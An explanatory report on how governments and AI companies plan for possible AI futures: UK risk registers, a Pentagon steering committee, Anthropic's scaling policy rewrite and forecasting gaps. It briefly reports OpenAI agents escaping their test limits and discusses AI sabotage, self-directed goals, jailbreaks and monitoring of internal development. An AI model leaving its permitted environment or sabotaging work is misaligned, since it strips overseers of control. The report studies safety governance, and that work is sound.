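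A department might plan a national retraining scheme for people who lose office jobs to AI, and fund it from income tax. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress stalls and AI displaces mainly junior staff in fields such as customer service and accountancy, so a modest scheme might be enough. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, income tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises, so the scheme would run short of money when the most people needed it. Courses in office skills would also be of little use, because most of the new jobs need manual dexterity, physical presence or human contact. The department could find another source of money and change what the courses teach without knowing which scenario is more likely.

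Choosing what to measure is harder. Junior hiring falls in both scenarios, so tracking it would not help the department tell them apart. The department would learn more by tracking how many displaced workers find another job, since only half of them do in Transformation Economy.

The Office declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are, yet some of its key findings read like forecasts. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced AI until 2030. But in Open Frontier, one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at that level. An official who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that Open Frontier was unlikely and skip it, which would defeat the purpose of including it. The Office could avoid this by stating which findings hold in all five scenarios and which are its own expectations.

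If the finance ministry and the employment department use the same scenarios as a baseline, they are less likely to plan for different levels of unemployment. But they will also share the set's omissions, such as a future in which AI is highly capable but few organisations use it. The Office encourages departments to write more specific scenarios for their own areas, and says further economic modelling is under way in the government's Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute.

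### AI in the British risk registers

Britain also uses risk assessments to bring possible futures into planning. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and estimates how likely each is and how much harm it could do. The register concentrates on acute risks, such as a cyberattack or a flood. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term risks and has a chapter on the use and capability of AI.

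In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The responsible minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss of control. He did not say whether the next national register would include it.

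Another question the same day was about how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control. Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by describing research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps, but he named no mechanism for coordinating departments.

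The choice of register matters because officials use the national register to prepare for emergencies. Classifying a risk as chronic encourages gradual work, such as research and new standards. But a loss of control could begin suddenly, and in the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, it was the type of AI crisis governments seemed least able to handle by improvising. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or public trust, but it is a poor basis for deciding who should act in the first hours of an incident.

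Officials may find it easier to add an event to the register once something like it has happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that one July update added attacks on water, police and digital systems, as well as an outage like the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. AI incidents have begun to provide such precedents. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asks Narayan for an update on several AI issues, beginning with the escape of several OpenAI agents from their test limits in July.

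By then Narayan had become Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with a seat at Cabinet and posts in both the Cabinet Office and a reorganised business and science department. The Cabinet Office answers to parliament for the national register, so the change may bring the two registers closer. It could also leave it unclear for a while who maintains the technology department's list.

### An American futures office closes

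Until 2025, the United States had an office for long-range futures called the Strategic Futures Group. It worked within the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The group's main task was to write *Global Trends*, a public report that appeared every four years.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director, closed the group as part of a reorganisation. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), the whole agency was to shrink from nearly 2,000 people in February to about 1,300. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It says Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and found that it broke professional analytic standards to promote an agenda contrary to the president's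 national security priorities.

Former officials instead told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI's statement doesn't settle the matter because it gives no example of a standard the report broke. Its second complaint, that the report conflicted with the president's priorities, is a strange one to make about a futures report, since such a conflict doesn't show that a description of the world in 2040 is wrong or badly argued. Officials write about unwelcome futures so that a government can find out where its priorities might fail.

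Gabbard also directed IARPA, which had funded the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, to invest in solving near-term problems rather than in long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. The directive could still allow forecasting research, much of which concerns the next few months, but it leaves less room for questions about AI in the 2030s.

### A committee that Congress required

Four months after the group closed, Congress ordered the Pentagon to do its own futures work through the annual defence authorisation act. AI provisions are often added to this act because it is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a bill introduced in July (Rounds, 2025). The provision that became law on 18 December 2025 has a broader name but kept the bill's deadline of 1 April 2026.

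Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the department's heads of research, purchasing, intelligence and finance, and its chief AI officer. They have six duties:

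- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI
- analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect the department's networks, training and commanders
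- develop a strategy with ethical and technical limits, ways for people to override AI, resource needs and measurable goals
- analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and prepare options for defence

The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027 and must include an unclassified part, which the department has to publish. The provision expires on 31 December 2027.

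Congress asked for an analysis of AI's "forecasted trajectory" but did not specify how to make the forecasts. The committee does not have to give probabilities, write several scenarios or keep a record that others could score later. Lawfare points out that the act also leaves AGI undefined. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary so much with the definition that the committee would do well to agree on one at its first meeting.

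It is unclear whether that meeting has taken place. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in the legal commentary *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may still have met the deadline. But the commentary calculates that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and notes that Congress gave it no staff or money of its own. The committee's members run much of the American military. If they hand the work to subordinates, the report may satisfy Congress but postpone the difficult disagreements.

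The authors consider both outcomes possible. The Pentagon has used some similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, while others have mostly served to show Congress that it was doing something. Much depends on whether particular members of Congress keep asking about the committee. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth asking for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that he wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine the country's security practices and consider what sabotage of an advanced model might look like. These questions are useful for intelligence analysts, but only the last has much to do with preparing for several possible futures.

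Meanwhile, the department has been making the decisions the committee is supposed to inform. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told it to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which does not quite do what its operators intend. In June the White House ordered a review of purchasing rules within 120 days, so that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. That deadline fell in early October, almost four months before the committee's report. The department may therefore have signed the contracts before the committee can warn of any futures in which speed is dangerous.

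### RAND's advice and forecasts

American officials also get studies of possible futures from outside government. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) is an interview with Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office before he joined RAND. Mitre and the engineer Joel Predd had written a paper that describes five problems AGI would create for national security but does not predict when or whether it will arrive. They advise against a strategy that solves one problem but makes the others worse. For example, a crash programme to build AGI first might keep the United States ahead but push China into a race. A moratorium might reduce the danger of an uncontrollable system but let another country take the lead.

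This is the reasoning behind a robust policy, in a form that a busy official can absorb in ten minutes. But it gives no probabilities and does not compare specific options, so an official can agree with all of it and still not know what to fund. Mitre's most practical recommendation is for the government to avoid technological surprise by learning what current systems can do and might soon be able to do.

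The RAND Forecasting Initiative supplies probabilities. It recently ran a student competition with Metaculus in which participants answered 21 policy questions. The examples RAND gives concern North Korean nuclear tests, the risk of coups in Africa and Russia's economic growth, and none concerns AI. The five most accurate forecasters shared $3,853, and those who wrote the best comments on what might drive events won $3,800. Paying for reasons as well as accuracy is a good idea, because an official can do more with an explanation of what would make a coup likely than with a probability alone.

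RAND also offers some participants a route to becoming one of its professional forecasters, so the contest is partly a recruitment tool. In its announcement, RAND does not name any official who requested or received any of the 21 forecasts. An official who had commissioned a question would probably read the answer, but when organisers choose the questions themselves, somebody has to notice that the forecasts matter.

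### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the White House set up a task force with much better access to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force will coordinate federal AI policy and has 120 days to report to Donald Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose agency closed its long-range futures group the year before.

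The task force's report should arrive around February 2027, within weeks of the Pentagon committee's. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is the Pentagon's head of research, which also gives him a seat on the committee. The two bodies could share their analysis, or people who were supposed to serve on both could focus on the more prominent one.

According to press reports, the task force will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. Such a duty would help scenario planners, who need signposts to tell which scenario is unfolding. At present, much of the evidence on how advanced models behave reaches governments only if a company discloses it.

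Democratic Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection is stronger, because a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. But the committee that Congress did authorise expires at the end of 2027, so it is only slightly more permanent.

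### European and international bodies

*The closing window for AI governance*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend and may commit institutions to rules that don't fit how AI develops. The Act also leaves out defence, labour market disruption and concentration of power, which all feature in the think tank's scenarios.

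The centre recommends more technical expertise throughout government, faster procedures for revising policy, and foresight that pairs scenarios with specific numerical projections. For example, it cites estimates that the effective computing power behind leading models, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow between about 1,700-fold and 3,400-fold over three years, roughly the time the AI Act took to pass. Legislators may therefore need to change a computing threshold between the first draft and the final vote, although this growth doesn't mean that a model becomes thousands of times more useful.

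The centre's argument that rapid change lies ahead however capable AI becomes is less convincing. It relies on rapid change occurring across the centre's scenarios, but the centre's staff chose those scenarios, so agreement among them is not independent evidence. Changes that have already begun support the claim better. For example, some companies require managers to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person.

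International bodies mostly supply material for national governments to use. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, has a set of AI governance scenarios that the centre links to an October 2024 meeting of its Global Strategy Group. Presenting scenarios at such a meeting brings them to member governments' attention, but each government still decides for itself whether and how to use them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached British planners through the Government Office for Science, which cites the 2026 edition in its scenarios as evidence that AI systems can pass professional exams and outperform specialists with doctorates on some open-ended science questions. British departments that use these scenarios may therefore rely on the report indirectly.

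One difficulty in planning for an international agreement is that governments can see large data centres in satellite images but cannot tell from outside whether the computers are training a harmless model or a dangerous one. In Augmented Growth, one of the British scenarios, allied countries struggle to confirm that anyone complies with their shared safety standards. Without such information, an international body could write excellent scenarios and still not know which one was unfolding. The centre suggests that serious cooperation may become possible only after an incident forces leaders to act. In that case, work done beforehand could matter a great deal, because negotiators would have a draft to start from.

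### Which routes reach a decision

A legal duty protects futures work from officials who don't want it. Gabbard could close the Strategic Futures Group in a reorganisation, whereas a Secretary of Defense who dislikes the steering committee still owes Congress a report. But it is much easier for Congress to require a report than to ensure that people think about its subject. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the committee with a team that the same act creates to assess the Pentagon's AI models. That team must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, so members can notice delays early. They suggest that a similar requirement might have helped the steering committee, which owes Congress nothing between its report and its expiry 11 months later.

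A budget process may have more influence, because officials who ask for money have to choose between options. Congress seems to have had this in mind. The committee must estimate the funding, staff and infrastructure its strategy needs and set goals that help the department to budget, and the department's finance chief is a member. The timing is poor, though, because American presidents are supposed to send Congress their budget request by early February, only days after the report is due. Unless the committee shares its drafts, the first request it can really influence is the next one, which officials will prepare during 2027 and send after the committee has expired.

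Putting a risk on a national register gives emergency planners a defined event to prepare for. This suits a cyberattack on the water supply better than a gradual loss of human influence over decisions. For AI, officials could leave slow changes in the chronic analysis and add a few sudden incidents to the main register. They would have to estimate the likelihood of each incident, but a wide range would be enough to start deciding who responds.

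Briefing a minister or president is the fastest way to bring a scenario into planning, but the briefing's influence depends on that person's interest, and outsiders may never learn whether it changed anything. A government that wanted a better record of how scenarios affect policy could require any department requesting budget money for a long-term AI policy to name the scenario in which the policy does worst and explain what the department changed as a result. For a testing institute, that scenario might be Open Frontier, where models spread before anyone has tested them, and the department would have to show the finance ministry what the institute's engineers would do.

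## How AI companies build expected futures into safety and investment plans

AI companies mostly choose for themselves which futures to plan for. The three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) are an early public example. A finance ministry, by contrast, can withhold money from a department that has no plan for its worst scenario.

### Anthropic's three cases

| Case | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
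|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient, and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps shift towards helping policymakers with problems such as widespread automation |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
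| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster, and warn the world in time to stop dangerous development |

At the easier end of the intermediate case, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining methods it already had. At the harder end, it saw interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as its most promising approach. It also described a near-pessimistic case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

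Anthropic didn't assign probabilities to the three cases. It chose a portfolio of research meant to be useful in all of them, mainly to produce better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a system is. The measurements show that a system can be trusted if safety is easy, and the failure of the techniques is evidence for stopping if safety is impossible. This is close to a robust policy, because the company doesn't have to know which case is true before it starts work.

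Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so reassuring test results would be compatible with both. It therefore proposed to assume that it might be in a pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not say how much evidence would be sufficient or which finding would make it stop. The scenarios also gave Anthropic little reason to reconsider its main business decision, which was to build the largest models. It argued that serious safety research requires such models and that only they could provide compelling evidence of danger. Building them looks like a mistake only in the pessimistic case, and Anthropic would already have built them by the time it could recognize that case.

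The company did say it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy six months later, in September 2023.

### If-then commitments

That policy consisted of if-then commitments, promises to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. The developer has to do four things:

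1. Name a dangerous capability, in this case advising somebody without expertise on how to produce and release such a weapon.
2. Set a threshold. Here the model crosses it if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success.
3. Test whether a model is near the threshold.
4. Apply the safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it.

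A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development once tests showed that the threshold was close.

Testing is the hardest step. The most informative experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody should run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless substance that is similarly difficult to make, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model to learn where advice helps most. Most developers use quick tests, such as biology questions, that are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may only know a lot of biology.

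Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't know how to get its best performance, or overestimate it if it has memorised similar problems. Developers can allow for some of this error by applying the safeguards once a model appears to be approaching the threshold.

### Why a promise without a date needs a forecast

One attraction of an if-then commitment is that people who disagree about timing can both accept it without settling their disagreement. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability will arrive within two years will expect expensive safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will arrive in 50 years will expect little more than regular tests.

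Engineers building the safeguards still need a target date, because a trigger is of little use if the response isn't ready in time. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that companies use internal predictions to draw up a roadmap, and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by the time they expect a model with the dangerous capability.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards give a rough idea of the time required. They protect against misuse for weapons and against theft of model weights by most attackers. Anthropic published plans for them in October 2024, when some of the security measures were already in place, and activated the full set in May 2025. The remaining work therefore took about seven months.

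The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous threshold. If effective computing power grows 12- to 15-fold a year, that buffer lasts eight or nine months, barely longer than the final stretch of work on ASL-3.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and judged the risk minimal. The revised policy replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect results. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests. The longer interval was a reasonable trade, but six months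 of growth at the same pace would use up most of a sixfold buffer.

It proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

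This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain threshold when the precaution isn't too burdensome. It works much less well when the precaution is to stop development, because a company will want stronger evidence before stopping, and the model may become obsolete before the company can collect it.

Some evidence suggests that the commitment changed what Anthropic did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the policy with making the company's models harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their restrictions) on the weapons topics it covered. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made that help easier to get. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Still, he is openly unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort, and he worries that focusing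 on protecting model weights led the company to neglect duller improvements to its general security.

### How three companies' frameworks look ahead

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of Anthropic adopting its own. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as the Carnegie Endowment described them in September 2024.

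| Framework | What happens at a threshold | If the safeguards are not ready | How the company looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI rates models from low to critical in four risk categories | No release above a "medium" rating after safeguards, and no further development above "high" | Roadmaps for future safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | The company chooses safeguards case by case | It puts work on hold or adds other protocols, such as more precise tests | Early-warning tests |
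| Anthropic, 2026 | The company applies its own planned safeguards and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry | It promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Public goals with target dates, and a statement of when one threshold might arrive |

Engineers can plan more easily under a framework like OpenAI's from 2024, because it sets out in advance what the company may do at each rating. Google DeepMind's approach avoided committing the company to a safeguard that might prove useless, but left the security team to guess what it would have to build. The company said it intended to match specific safeguards to each threshold in a later version. It also has the option of adding more precise tests. These can show that a model is further from a threshold than it seemed, which gives the company more time, but they do not protect anyone if the model has already reached the threshold.

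Anthropic has moved the other way, from prescribed safeguards towards flexibility. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover AI that could help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could kill on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out disastrous sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. For future models, Anthropic now prefers to require a strong argument that the danger is contained, and no longer lists specific controls in advance. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

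### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

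Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak public case. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher thresholds were more than a single company could put in place. RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND judged that meeting it was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe.

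According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the corresponding safeguards in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. The old policy implied that Anthropic should slow down if the safeguards would be late, but the company changed the policy instead.

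Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted risk assessments. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the business, everyone involved had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure.

Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised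 to do for models of that strength, so it had not ignored the danger. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was about to cross it.

The replacement threshold has also been difficult to define. By July 2026, a model met it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if AI was doing much of the research and progress would otherwise have slowed. The threshold therefore marks the start of runaway acceleration, and a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers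 without crossing it. The separate threshold for sabotage is meant to cover the danger of that dependence.

### What replaced the pause pledge

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing ASL-3 protections and adds two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets ambitious but non-binding goals. The Risk Report, due every three to six months, must describe the models' abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic published the first Risk Report in February 2026. The reports also cover some models the company uses only internally, which matters for a testing institute that would otherwise see a model only shortly before release.

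The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the risk anyway. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

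Objections came quickly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say that breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny, and that keeping it would have been credible evidence of real danger because pausing would have hurt the company. A Risk Report that admits high risk but justifies release anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more, and note that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

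In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. In a second post on the policy, he says that its basic design principle is flexibility and that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions.

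Those promises were weaker than they looked, because a footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They initially reacted negatively, but came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

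The critics have the better argument about incentives. A pledge to pause matters most when safeguards are forecast to be late, and that is when Anthropic withdrew its pledge. But the company's point about honest risk assessment is also sound, because a threshold provides no protection if nobody dares to declare that it has been reached. Anthropic could have addressed both concerns more fully. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, which would have cost much less than a pause and would not have depended on what rivals did.

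### Dated goals and the European code

The roadmap lets readers compare Anthropic's forecasts with its preparations. In the 19 October 2026 version, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then.

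Some of Anthropic's deadlines are tight. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for theft, sabotage and other suspicious behaviour. It has set the same deadline for a system that investigates cyberattacks by its users with little or no human help. A policy proposal on how governments might control the pace of AI development is due on 15 January. But the broad effort to strengthen security against theft and tampering has a target of 1 July 2027, possibly several months after the automated research arrives.

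The record so far is mixed. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company finished one goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build internal tests that found more weaknesses in its safeguards than participants in its public bounty programme did. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. The comparisons used eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological misuse, so they show little about other kinds of attack.

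Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to September to work on basic security first, which seems sensible. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" that phase, although it had paid little attention to the physical security controls. It also retired its goal for checking that models follow their constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave. The company had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended, and it had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. Publishing these changes is useful, but readers can't check Anthropic's assessments of its own progress.

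Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to develop risk scenarios and to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier. The scenarios describe how a more capable model could cause harm, and the estimate indicates how long the company has to prevent it.

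Anthropic's statement about early 2027 comes close to such an estimate, but it gives only the earliest date the company finds plausible. It would be consistent with either a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of automated research by March 2027. A regulator would need at least a range of dates with probabilities to tell whether a security goal due in July is probably late or early. The roadmap is vaguer about the more advanced biological weapons threshold, which it lists without a date among potential advances "in the next few months". Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the roadmap may not be its full answer to the code. Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with the safety reports the code calls for.

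Publishing a range would also give a company a forecasting record. If Anthropic gave a 30 per cent chance of crossing a threshold by the end of 2027, outsiders could score that forecast along with the company's others. Some forecasts would be hard to score because the thresholds are not clearly defined, which is another reason to define them well.

### Thresholds and incidents

Incidents, as well as tests, can reveal that a system is dangerous. An incident like the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 can justify stopping work whether or not any model has crossed a threshold.

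Capability thresholds are poorly suited to such incidents. Anthropic's current policy says the company must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An incident might prompt that determination but does not automatically require it. Anthropic says it can pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. A pause after an incident would therefore depend on its leaders' judgement at the time.

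The clearest case of a company acting under a threshold is Anthropic's ASL-3 decision of May 2025, which led to stronger safeguards rather than a pause. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and could afford them. A company could prepare for incidents in a similar way by deciding which training runs and tests it will stop if an agent leaves its permitted environment, and what investigators must establish before work resumes. This rule would not require a forecast of when an incident will happen, and it would be easier to apply than a biology threshold because an escape is usually less ambiguous than a test score.

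### Bets on computing power

The same companies forecast AI progress when they decide how much computing capacity to buy. Anthropic explained its reasoning in a 2023 statement. Members of its founding team had worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with more computation and data, and used them to justify training OpenAI's GPT-3. Anthropic also observed that training the largest models still cost far less than big scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

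In 2019 its founders thought progress might stall on logical reasoning, long-term memory or the ability to handle images as well as text. When AI systems overcame several of these obstacles, the founders became more confident that rapid progress would continue. The obstacles served as signposts, although the company does not appear to have tied a particular investment to any of them.

Small differences in a forecast's annual growth rate become very large over a long horizon. Anthropic estimated that the computation used for the largest models had historically grown tenfold a year, while other estimates put growth since 2010 at four- to sixfold a year. Over ten years, tenfold and fivefold annual growth differ by a factor of about a thousand.

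Scaling laws also don't predict how many people will pay for the models. Anthropic planned for tenfold yearly growth but reported an annualised rate of roughly eightyfold, which is the growth a full year would bring if a shorter period's pace continued. Over three months, tenfold yearly growth means an increase of about 1.8 times, and eightyfold means about three times. A company that began with exactly enough capacity and expanded it as planned could serve only about 60 per cent of demand after three months at the faster rate, and an eighth after a year.

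Ordering computers for another year of eightyfold growth on this evidence would be rash, since a burst of demand can fade before a data centre opens. But a company that waits for a settled trend will have to turn customers away while it builds. It can limit its losses from either mistake by reserving land and electricity early, because they are slow to obtain, and ordering chips in stages as demand becomes clearer. It still pays for the reserved sites if the customers don't come.

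Investment plans also affect safety plans. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it was building more of its own facilities. A faster expansion would bring those goals forward. A company that orders data centres based on a forecast of rapid progress should use the same forecast to schedule its safeguards. A regulator who sees both plans could check whether it has done so.

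## Why forecasts often fail to reach decisions

An AI company that orders data centres because it expects rapid progress is acting on a forecast, but many forecasts that governments pay for never affect a decision. The US intelligence agencies, for example, spent ten years working on ways to combine forecasts from large crowds. The combined forecasts were often more accurate than traditional analysis, but the agencies hardly used them.

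To find out why forecasts often fail to reach decisions, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). All of them knew about the forecasting projects, and their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and recorded which ones each person's answers supported. They counted support permissively, and the average person's answers supported nearly two explanations.

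| Explanation | Interviewees who raised it | What they typically meant |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Little interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers do not see how to act on a number, and the project needs a senior sponsor |
| Lack of knowledge | 12 (48%) | Analysts and their readers do not know how accurate the forecasts have been |
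| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new system |
| Opaque methods | 2 (8%) | People distrust methods they do not know |

The top three are too close together to rank, since a difference of three people out of 25 could easily be chance.

Some interviewees thought that using crowd forecasts could harm an analyst's career. These forecasts can give a junior analyst as much say as a senior one, and they leave a record of who was wrong. No agency had the task of bringing such tools into use across the intelligence community, and one interviewee suggested that because everyone shared the responsibility, no one took it on.

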